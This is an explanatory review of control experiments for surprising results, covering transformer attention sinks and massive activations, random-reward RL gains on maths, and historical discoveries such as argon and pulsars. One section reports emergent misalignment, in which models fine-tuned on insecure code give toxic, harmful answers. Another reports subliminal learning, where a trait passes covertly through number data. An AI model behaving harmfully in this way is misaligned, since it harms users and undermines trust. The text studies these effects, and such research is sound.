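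Finally, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and their residual streams had no outliers. When every layer used the same rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for their calculations, but they almost disappeared there too when each layer had its own rotation.

Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, because it scales each weight's update separately and so treats the coordinates in which the weights are stored as special. They reached this conclusion by elimination and did not train a model without Adam. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, made that comparison. It points out that rotating a network's weights before training and rotating them back afterwards doesn't change the model that ordinary gradient descent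 produces, but does change the one that Adam produces.

### Attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found a related oddity while trying to run chatbots on very long conversations. A model stores the attention key and value of every earlier token, and keeping only the most recent ones saves memory. When the researchers did this with Llama-2-13B, the model failed as soon as the first few tokens dropped out.

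| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

The line breaks worked nearly as well as the original words, so the position of the first tokens mattered much more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens *attention sinks*. Softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. The researchers suggested that the head then puts the surplus attention on the first tokens, which every later token can attend to.

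This also explains why removing them is so harmful. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.01 to each of ten others. Without the first token, softmax raises the others to 0.1 each, so each has ten times as much influence on the head's output.

### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) connected attention sinks with extreme values in the residual stream. For a short sentence, Llama 2 7B has about 40,000 activations at a given layer. Their median magnitude is about 0.2, but up to four are far larger, reaching around 2,600. These *massive activations* always occur in the same two channels, on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

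Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, but they occur at very few tokens, whereas outlier features are large for many. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B version, and none was in a channel with massive activations.

The researchers then changed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear, setting them either to zero or to their average over 100 other texts, and let the rest of the calculation continue as normal. The table shows the resulting perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

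| Massive activations | Perplexity, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | Perplexity, 13B | Accuracy, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the values to zero removes both their usual size and their small variations between texts, while setting them to their mean removes only the variations. Using the mean did almost no harm, so the variations mattered little in these tests, and the damage from zeroing came from losing the usual size. The massive activations therefore work like a *bias*, a fixed number that a network adds whatever the input.

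Either test alone would have been misleading, because a researcher might have concluded from zeroing the values that they stored vital information about the text, or from setting them to their mean that they did nothing.

As a control, Mingjie Sun and colleagues also zeroed an equal number of median-sized activations, which did no harm. This control is weak because zeroing a median-sized activation changes it by only about 0.2, while zeroing the large ones changes them by hundreds or thousands. Changing ordinary activations by equally large amounts might also wreck the model.

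The researchers also found that most attention went to the tokens with massive activations, and that these tokens added nearly the same values to the attention output at every position. If the model was using them to create a bias, giving it a bias directly should make them unnecessary. To test this, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model in which each attention head had one extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. It performed as well as the standard model and had no massive activations.

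### Registers in vision models

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that some patches in plain background areas had extremely large activations. They concluded that the networks were reusing these patches for internal calculations, which spoiled the maps of what the network had found in each part of the image. When they added a few blank tokens called *registers* to the input, the large activations disappeared from the patches and the maps became smoother.

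Darcet and colleagues suggested that registers gather information about the whole image. Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing every register's activations at every layer with their averages over 10,000 images. Registers fixed this way can't carry information about the current image, yet ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four models. For this task at least, registers also seem to work as biases.

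Researchers can also clear the patches without retraining the model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create the large activations and edits their outputs in the trained model.

How common the effect appears to be depends partly on how it is defined. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) labels the largest 2 per cent of tokens in each model as outliers. This is useful for comparing them with other tokens, but it finds outliers in every model. Mingjie Sun and colleagues counted an activation as massive only if its magnitude was above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median. By that standard, two of the three vision models they examined had massive activations, and MAE did not.

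### Where the values come from

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (March 2026), Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the extreme values to certain channels of the residual stream. The middle blocks change those channels much less, so the values persist. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel them by adding similar values of the opposite sign.

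In Llama 2 7B, the values come from a feed-forward block. Shangwen Sun and colleagues approximated its output in channel k as:

output_k ≈ λ_k × (s · h)²

Here h is the token's normalized activations, s is a particular direction, and λ_k measures how strongly the block amplifies channel k. If a token's match with s doubles, the output quadruples. The few channels with a very large λ_k share nearly the same s, so they become large together, in nearly fixed proportions.

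The first token triggers this amplifier because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Attention therefore transforms it in the same way in every text and moves it towards s. In each of the seven models tested, more than 98 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect.

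Normalization then makes these tokens look almost identical to the next attention block. It divides a token's activations by their root mean square, the square root of their average square. The four largest magnitudes that Mingjie Sun and colleagues reported for Llama 2 7B show the effect. The first pair presumably belongs to the first token and the second to a full stop or line break. With 4,096 channels, and leaving out the learned multipliers, normalization gives:

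| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Before normalization | 2,622 and 1,547 | 802 and 477 |
| After normalization | 55.1 and 32.5 | 55.0 and 32.7 |
| An ordinary value of 0.2 after normalization | 0.004 | 0.014 |

The second pair was less than a third of the size of the first, but afterwards the two pairs are nearly equal and almost nothing specific to the token remains. The resulting keys are therefore nearly the same in every text. An attention head can learn queries that match them better than most other keys, which makes the token an attention sink.

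### Competing explanations

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute Shangwen Sun and colleagues' formula for the amplifier in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. The feed-forward block passes some of its values through a function called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. Shangwen Sun and colleagues assumed that SiLU leaves the relevant values nearly unchanged. Mao and colleagues compared these values before and after SiLU, using measures of similarity on which 1 would mean no change. Llama 2 7B scored 0.97 for direction and 0.81 for overall size, but QwQ-32B scored only 0.30 and 0.12. Of the six models they examined, only Llama 2 7B roughly fitted the assumption. Shangwen Sun and colleagues had derived their formula from that model and noted that the details differ in others.

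Mao and colleagues argue instead that a single input channel controls the amplifier. In Llama 3.2 1B, that channel had a value of 8.8 for the first token of one text, while no other channel exceeded 2. They then fed the block random numbers. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest number into this channel, but not when they moved it into either of two other channels.

The channel can trigger massive activations, but it may not be their only cause in real text. The researchers changed the channel's value for the first token of ten ordinary sentences. When they set it to zero, close to its value for ordinary tokens, the first token's share of attention in the next layer stayed at about 0.89. The share fell to 0.46 only when they set the channel to about −7.5 or below. Something else in the input must therefore help sustain the attention sink.

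Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, focus on the normalization step just before the feed-forward block. In Qwen3-4B, this step's learned multipliers enlarge the first token far more than other tokens at one layer, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it further. The group weakened the effect by masking some channels before attention, which partly reduced the sinks and raised a fine-tuned model's scores on five tests by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Such small gains are weak evidence that ordinary sinks are too strong, because the choice of test questions could account for some of the improvement.

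These three accounts concern how the values arise. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* takes a different view of their purpose, arguing that massive activations and sinks together keep attention from mixing too much information between tokens.

### Training models without them

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur on the same tokens. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested whether one can exist without the other by training models with 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The *sink ratio* in the table measures how widespread attention sinks are.

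| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalize each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replace normalization with a function that limits each value separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Compute the loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Add a gate that depends on the current token | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

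Normalizing each block's output greatly reduced the largest activations but left sinks almost as common. Training only on predictions that follow a long stretch of text made sinks much rarer, while the largest activation grew tenfold. Neither change worsened perplexity. Large activations and sinks can therefore occur separately. Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby tokens, which matters most when a model also has to learn from short texts.

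They also replaced the feed-forward blocks with simpler ones and, in one model, with additional attention layers. Massive activations and sinks still appeared, although the largest activations were smaller in some designs. A network can therefore build up large values in other ways, so the dispute over the amplifier's exact formula matters less than it might seem.

The comparison relies on perplexity, which is an average over many predictions and might not reveal the loss of a particular ability. The researchers also give a single figure for each setting, so a difference of 0.1 may just be variation between seeds.

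### A gate that replaces the sink

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, had already trained models almost free of sinks by adding a gate to attention. They multiplied each head's output Y by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token's activations X:

gated output = Y × σ(XW)

W is a matrix of learned weights, and the function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A head with nothing useful to add can now reduce its output directly instead of directing its attention to a sink. The researchers compared several versions in a model with 15 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens:

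| Design | Attention on first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Gate on the output of attention | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Gate on the values before attention | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Gate on the output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

When the gate was applied to the values, the massive activations shrank greatly, but the first token still received nearly a third of all attention. This is further evidence that attention sinks don't require massive activations.

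The limited gate could not shut a head off, and the sinks remained. It still achieved almost half of the improvement in perplexity, so removing sinks can't be the only benefit of gating. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the extra flexibility the gate gives the network. The added weights alone don't explain the benefit, because adding the same number of weights as extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

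The gate also made training more stable, nearly eliminating loss spikes in a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. In a deeper model of the same size, training with standard attention diverged at a learning rate of 0.008, while the gated version trained normally. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations make training less vulnerable to rounding errors, but they did not isolate this cause.

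The largest difference appeared on long texts. After the researchers extended the models' context limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text test at the new limit, and the standard model scored 31.7. Before the extension, their scores at 32,000 tokens were almost the same (79.8 and 79.5), so sinks seem to do little harm at lengths the model has trained on.

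### Used by a model, or necessary to it

A trained model *uses* an activation if changing it alters the model's performance more than a comparable change elsewhere would. An activation is *necessary* if no model trained for the same task could do as well without it. Ablating an activation in a trained model can show only that the model uses it, because the other weights were learned with the activation present and are not retrained after it is removed.

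Training can make a model depend heavily on a component that does little to improve it, as Xiao and colleagues' experiments show. They trained a model with 160 million weights that had a dedicated sink token at the start of every training text. With that token and the most recent 1,023 tokens in memory, the model's perplexity was 18.01. When they ablated the dedicated token, perplexity rose to 1,235. An ordinary model of the same size, trained without such a token, reached 18.05 when it kept the first four tokens of the text in memory.

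A single successful retraining is enough to show that something is unnecessary, at least for that model size and test. Failed attempts can't prove that it is necessary, since a better design might still succeed. Even a success may show only that the network can do the same job in another way, because explicit biases, registers and gates all replace mechanisms that the network otherwise develops during training. The experiments therefore show that language models can do without massive activations, and without most attention sinks if they have a gate, but not that a model could do equally well if its heads had no way to hold back their output.

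Someone compressing an existing model only needs to know that the model uses these values, because rounding them away would ruin it. Someone designing a new model can try to prevent them from arising.

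## Control runs for surprising results of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After further training, a model's score may rise even though the training gave it nothing to learn from, or the model may pick up a preference that none of its training examples mention. Researchers list the possible causes of such anomalies and do a control run for each.

### Mathematics gains from random rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a model learns from rewards for its own answers. For mathematics, it answers each question several times, and a program gives a reward of 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, converts each reward r_i into an *advantage*:

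advantage_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If a coin toss decides every reward, an answer's advantage is zero on average, so training should not improve the model.

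In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found large gains when they trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems. The table shows its scores after 300 steps with different rewards.

| Which answers earn the reward | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ones | 78.5% | 29.1 |
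| Those that match the model's most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| Those that match a particular wrong answer | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Random ones | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Any with a result in the required box | 63.2% | 13.8 |

If most of the answers given random rewards are correct, most of the penalised answers are correct too, and the two effects cancel out. The high share of correct answers therefore doesn't by itself explain why random rewards work.

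The group repeated the training on eight other models. Llama and OLMo models hardly improved with random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. The group also tested two published methods that need little or no correct feedback, and with few exceptions these too helped only Qwen models. The gains therefore depended on something particular to Qwen, which left several explanations to test:

| Possible explanation | Control |
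|---|---|
| An unsuitable prompt made the untrained model look weak | Test the untrained model with other prompts |
| The model had already seen the test questions | Train and test it on new problems |
| The algorithm favours some answers even without useful rewards | Change the algorithm |

### Whether the starting score was too low

The control that takes the least compute is to test the original model with different prompts, without further training. Shao and colleagues tried five prompts. The model scored 49.4 per cent with the default prompt and between 55.8 and 63.2 per cent with three others. It scored highest, 68.8 per cent, with a paragraph of lorem ipsum, which is meaningless placeholder text.

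Random rewards had raised the score to 70.8 per cent, only 2 points more than the Latin prompt did, and chance could easily produce that difference on 500 questions. Correct rewards still scored almost 10 points higher. Most of the Latin prompt's benefit didn't come from making answers easier for the grading program to read. The share of readable answers rose only from 78.9 to 84.1 per cent, and another prompt made 93.1 per cent of answers readable but scored only 61.6 per cent.

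This comparison somewhat favours the untrained model, because its score comes from the best of five prompts and the trained model might also score higher with a different prompt. However, when Shao and colleagues repeated the training with several prompts, three that had produced different scores before training produced similar scores after it. Training may therefore provide much of the same improvement as a better prompt.

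Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised tests had. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in a proper test.

### Whether the model had seen the questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' training data contained the test questions, a problem called *contamination*. The researchers gave models the first 60 per cent of each question and asked them to continue it.

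| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: rest of the question reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: correct answer given without the full question | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, a newer test: rest reproduced exactly | 0% | 0% |

Qwen's training data almost certainly included many of the MATH-500 questions, but this doesn't prove that random rewards work by helping the model recall the answers. Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which recall of the original answers would not explain.

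Wu and colleagues therefore generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the training on those with five or ten steps. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. They concluded that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

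However, their control changed more than contamination. The new problems were long calculations, unlike the varied questions in MATH-500, and random rewards might fail on them for that reason. Results on AIME, a difficult school competition, also fit the contamination account, though each year's test has only 30 questions. Random rewards raised the score on the 2024 questions by 10.2 points. On the 2025 questions, which were written after the model's training data ended, all the rewards that did not depend on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

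### Whether the algorithm was biased

GRPO limits how much a token's probability can change between one batch of answers and the next. It stops pushing the probability further once the ratio of new to old goes above 1.2 or below 0.8. The upper limit is 0.024 for a token with a probability of 0.02, but 1.02 for a token with a probability of 0.85, and since no probability can exceed 1, that limit never applies. Shao and colleagues argue that this *clipping* favours whatever the model already tends to do, even when rewards are random.

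One such habit was writing Python code, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B did in 65 per cent of its answers although it could not run the code. These answers were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the rest. During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually rose to 95.6 per cent. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this change would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, nearly half of the gain.

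The group then changed this habit. Making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. When the group rewarded boxed results only when the answer contained no Python, training no longer helped Qwen. But rewarding wrong answers still helped without Python, so code can't be the only useful habit.

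Tests of clipping gave conflicting results. Shao and colleagues saw consistent gains with clipping and none on average without it, although some of the runs without it improved. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model and often saw gains without clipping and declines with it. They found that clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But with random rewards the ordinary signal averages to zero, so a much smaller bias from clipping could add up over many steps.

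Oertell, Zhan and colleagues replaced GRPO entirely with two algorithms designed to follow the true average gradient. With random rewards, these left the model's score unchanged, while GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another. They also tested GRPO without a language model, on a choice between two options that were equally good on average, and it drifted towards whichever option had been more likely at the start. Random rewards can therefore change a model through the algorithm alone, but whether its score rises depends on the model's existing tendencies and, to a large extent, on chance.

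### Gains that survived the controls

Chen and colleagues also saw gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before the unclipped training broke down. This doesn't rule out contamination, because both the original Llama and the stronger model showed signs of having been trained on the test.

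Their explanation is that a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. They calculate how much of the advantage that correct answers should receive is lost when the rewards are random. If n of G answers are correct, the average loss is:

average loss = n(G − n)/G

The loss is 3 when 12 of 16 answers are correct, compared with 4 when half are correct. But accurate rewards would have given the correct answers a total advantage of 3, so random rewards remove all of it on average. The formula helps explain why stronger models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

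Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this explanation with two checkpoints of an OLMo model, one from the end of its main training and a later one from shortly after it began training on more specialised text. They then trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same. The problems were newly generated, so memorised test answers cannot be the whole explanation. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

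| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Best final score | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers, so the quality of the answers can't fully explain the gains. But the best scores are misleading. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. The fourth row is better evidence, because the average gain would still be about 12 points without its best run.

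In another control, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the score of the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. When they replaced the instruction too, every score stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The model can't have been recalling answers to questions it never saw, so the instruction probably prompted a useful way of answering, which some runs happened to reinforce.

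*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the cause unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Random rewards can raise a score, sometimes on new problems, but there is little evidence that they teach a model new mathematics. In their revised paper of February 2026, Shao and colleagues warn that such gains may not reflect improved ability. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using meaningless rewards as a control when testing new training methods. In the original experiment, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did. The 7.7-point difference is a much better estimate of what the correct feedback contributed than the full gain.

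### Misbehaviour after training on insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect, known as *emergent misalignment*, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

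Any further training might weaken a model's earlier safety training, so Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code. These models did not develop the broader misbehaviour, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it.

A second control tested whether training on insecure code causes the broader misbehaviour regardless of why the code was written. The training examples presented the insecure code as requested for teaching, and the broader misbehaviour again did not appear. This control is more informative than the first because it keeps the flawed code and changes only its apparent purpose. The result suggests that the models learned something from an assistant giving people flawed code without a good reason.

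The control result doesn't prove that the models understood the assistant's motives. They might instead have learned to misbehave only when a request mentions teaching, in which case ordinary questions would not reveal the problem. Researchers can check by asking the same questions in a similar educational setting.

The controls also don't establish the mechanism. Fine-tuning on insecure code may erode a model's safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests, or it may teach the model to behave harmfully in general. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers can repeat the fine-tuning on a model that has had no safety training. If that model also becomes more harmful, the erosion of safety training can't be the whole cause.

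### Preferences passed on through numbers

*Subliminal learning* is the transfer of a preference through data that seems unrelated to it. For example, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal.

The numbers might contain a hidden message about cats that any capable model could learn. To test this, researchers can train a student built from a different base model on the same numbers. If it also comes to prefer cats, the numbers probably carry a meaning that different models share. If only students built from the teacher's base model come to prefer cats, the transfer must depend on the weights the teacher and student shared at the start. Changing the probability of a number may then also change the probability of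 an unrelated word, because both depend on the same weights.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, kept the base model and changed the method of fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues had fine-tuned their openly available models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and adds a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

The *rank* r limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets its strength. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

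Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Every training example began with Qwen's standard system prompt, which gives the model's name and maker. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals, and the table shows the share afterwards.

| Prompt used in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
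|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same system prompt | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| No system prompt | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |

The effect disappeared when the group fine-tuned all the weights. This is evidence against a readable message in the numbers, since full fine-tuning should be able to learn such a message too. The effect also depended heavily on the word "Qwen" in the prompt. Applying the LoRA correction only at that word preserved most of the effect, while applying it everywhere else removed nearly all of it.

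Subliminal learning can be strong and repeatable under the right conditions, even though Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA. When they used a system prompt naming ChatGPT in both fine-tuning and testing, the student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9 per cent of its answers. LoRA is a common way to fine-tune models, so the effect could arise in practice. Nief and colleagues' conclusion may not apply to the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes them.

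### Which controls mattered most

For random rewards, the placeholder Latin prompt changed the interpretation most, because it produced nearly the same score as random-reward training without further training the model. Shao and colleagues included this test in their first paper, but only in an appendix, and their headline results used the prompt with the lowest starting score of the five. They also tested other model families and newer questions. The most important controls they left out were a direct check for memorised questions, training on new problems and a different algorithm.

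Betley and colleagues ran both of their main controls from the start, so critics could not simply attribute the result to fine-tuning in general or to the presence of insecure code. For subliminal learning, the most revealing control was varying the LoRA rank and then training all the weights. Cloud and colleagues had used only rank 8 for their openly available models, so they missed some preferences that transfer well at higher ranks, such as one for eagles, and could not see how much the effect depended on the training method.

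## Faults that proved to be discoveries in other sciences, and the reverse

Astronomers can't do a control run, because they can't remove a suspected cause from the sky and observe again. Scientists who find an anomaly in nature usually check a list of possible instrument faults instead. In several famous cases, they ruled out every fault on the list and the anomaly turned out to be a discovery. In others, equally careful scientists announced a discovery and later found the fault.

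### Excess noise in an antenna

In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories were converting a satellite antenna for radio astronomy. Radio astronomers express noise as the temperature of a resistor that would give off the same power. Penzias and Wilson expected the antenna to show about 3.3 K, with 2.3 K from the atmosphere and 1 K from the antenna's walls and the ground. Their first measurement gave about 7.5 K, according to *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation* (Wilson, 1978).

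They had compared the antenna with a reference source cooled by liquid helium. A mistake could have made the reference warmer than they calculated, but not colder than the 4.2 K helium. The antenna was clearly hotter than 4.2 K, so the excess came from the antenna or something beyond it.

| Suspected source | Check |
|---|---|
| Atmosphere | As the antenna tilted towards the horizon, the noise rose just as it should if the air overhead contributed 2.2 to 2.4 K |
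| New York City | Pointing the antenna at the city never gave a reading much above the temperature of the ground |
| Milky Way | Measurements at longer wavelengths implied only about 0.02 K, and the excess was the same in every direction |
| Solar system | The Earth's motion over a year made no difference |
| Particles from a nuclear explosion in 1962 | Their radiation should have faded over the year, but the noise did not |
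| Dirt and bad joints in the antenna | Cleaning it and taping the seams made little or no difference |
| Radiation from the ground | Tests with a transmitter in ten places showed that the antenna hardly responded to the ground |

The dirt came from a pair of pigeons that roosted in the narrow end of the horn. Penzias and Wilson removed the birds and cleaned the horn, but the noise hardly fell. Their original letter, *A Measurement of Excess Antenna Temperature at 4080 Mc/s* (1965), reported no observable change after they taped the seams, while Wilson later remembered a minor improvement from the cleaning and taping together.

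The investigation took about a year, partly because the two men waited almost nine months before disturbing the antenna. Wilson explains in *Two astronomical discoveries* that they wanted to finish another measurement first. Their final total was 6.7 K. They attributed 2.3 K of it to the atmosphere and 0.9 K to the antenna and the ground, which left 3.5 K (±1 K) unexplained.

Penzias learned of an explanation by chance when he mentioned the noise to a colleague, Bernard Burke, who had heard of calculations by Jim Peebles at Princeton. Peebles had worked out that a hot early universe would have left behind radiation at a temperature of at least 10 K. That was about three times what the antenna showed, but the Princeton group visited, examined the equipment and accepted the measurement. The two groups published letters side by side in 1965. Penzias and Wilson left the cosmology out of theirs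 because they thought the measurement might hold up even if the theory proved wrong.

Other evidence soon supported both. The Princeton group measured 3.0 K at a different wavelength in December 1965. Astronomers also realised that the radiation explained a temperature of 2.3 K that Andrew McKellar had calculated from interstellar cyanogen molecules in the early 1940s, which nobody had understood at the time.

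Engineers at Bell Laboratories had also encountered the excess before Penzias and Wilson. In 1959 one group balanced its noise budget by attributing 2 K to radiation from the ground, although the antenna should have picked up less than 0.1 K. In 1961 Edward Ohm measured 3.3 K more than the sum of the components, but the difference was within the margin of error. Penzias and Wilson had the advantage of a helium reference, which let them measure the excess by direct comparison instead of inferring it from a long sum.

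### A discrepancy in the weight of nitrogen

Lord Rayleigh's anomaly was much smaller in relative terms. In 1892 he weighed nitrogen prepared in two ways, one by removing the oxygen from air with hot copper and the other by using ammonia. The nitrogen made with ammonia was lighter by one part in 1,000. He asked chemists for suggestions in a letter to *Nature*, "Density of Nitrogen".

He had already tested for the obvious impurities. Leftover oxygen could have made the first gas too heavy, but only at about 1 per cent, and he could detect none. Hydrogen could have made the second gas too light, so he added hydrogen to the first gas before it went through the purifying apparatus. Its density did not change, so the apparatus was removing the hydrogen.

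In the lecture *Argon* (1895), Rayleigh says he first wanted to get rid of the discrepancy between the weights of his nitrogen samples. The step that mattered most was his decision to "magnify a small discrepancy with a view to finding out the explanation". Only about a seventh of the lighter gas had come from ammonia, and the rest from air, so he made nitrogen entirely from ammonia, and the difference grew about fivefold, to half a per cent. He then prepared nitrogen from other chemicals and weighed each sample in the same glass globe.

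| Source of the nitrogen | Samples | Range of weights (grams) | Mean (grams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, with the oxygen removed in three ways | 3 | 2.3100–2.3103 | 2.3102 |
| Five chemical preparations | 5 | 2.2985–2.3001 | 2.2990 |

Rayleigh's samples of nitrogen from air were on average 11.2 milligrams heavier than his samples of chemical nitrogen, a difference seven times the spread within either group. The one remaining explanation for the chemical nitrogen being too light was that some of its molecules had split into atoms. Rayleigh kept a sample for eight months, long enough for such atoms to recombine, and its density stayed the same. The nitrogen from air therefore had to contain something heavier.

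Rayleigh and the chemist William Ramsay isolated the gas, argon, about two years after the letter. Argon is about 1.43 times as heavy as nitrogen, so a 1.1 per cent share would explain the difference in weight, and they found about 1 per cent.

Henry Cavendish had probably produced argon more than a century before Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay identified it. He passed sparks through air to remove the nitrogen and was left with a small bubble, about 1/120 of the original volume, that would not react. Ramsay owned an account of this experiment and later found that he had once written "look into this" beside the passage.

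### "Scruff" on a chart recording

In the summer of 1967 Jocelyn Bell (later Bell Burnell), a doctoral student at Cambridge, was analysing by hand the output of a new radio telescope, which produced 96 feet of chart paper a day. In *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*, Bell Burnell (1979) recalls a bit of "scruff" that looked neither like a twinkling radio source nor quite like interference. She then realised that she had seen it before in the same part of the sky.

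Bell's supervisor, Antony Hewish, suspected interference or a flaring star. According to Hewish (1974), in *Pulsars and High Density Physics*, the source seemed to shift its position in the sky, which counted against an astronomical origin. The apparent shifts later turned out to be an effect of its changing brightness. For weeks Bell tried to record the signal at higher speed but got only receiver noise, because the source had faded. On 28 November she saw regular pulses about 1⅓ seconds apart.

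The signal was so regular that it looked man-made, but it kept *sidereal time*, which is measured by the stars and gains about four minutes a day on an ordinary clock. Equipment on Earth was unlikely to do that unless it belonged to another observatory, so Hewish asked other astronomers whether they were running anything at that hour. The group also ruled out radar reflected from the Moon, satellites in odd orbits, and effects from a large metal building near the telescope.

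Two colleagues then picked up the pulses with another telescope and separate receivers, which ruled out a fault in the original equipment. A third colleague, John Pilkington, measured how much later the pulses arrived at lower frequencies. Electrons in space delay low frequencies more than high ones, so the delay gave an estimate of the distance, about 65 parsecs (210 light years). Each pulse lasted about 16 milliseconds. Light travels 4,800 kilometres in that time, so the source could hardly be larger than a small planet.

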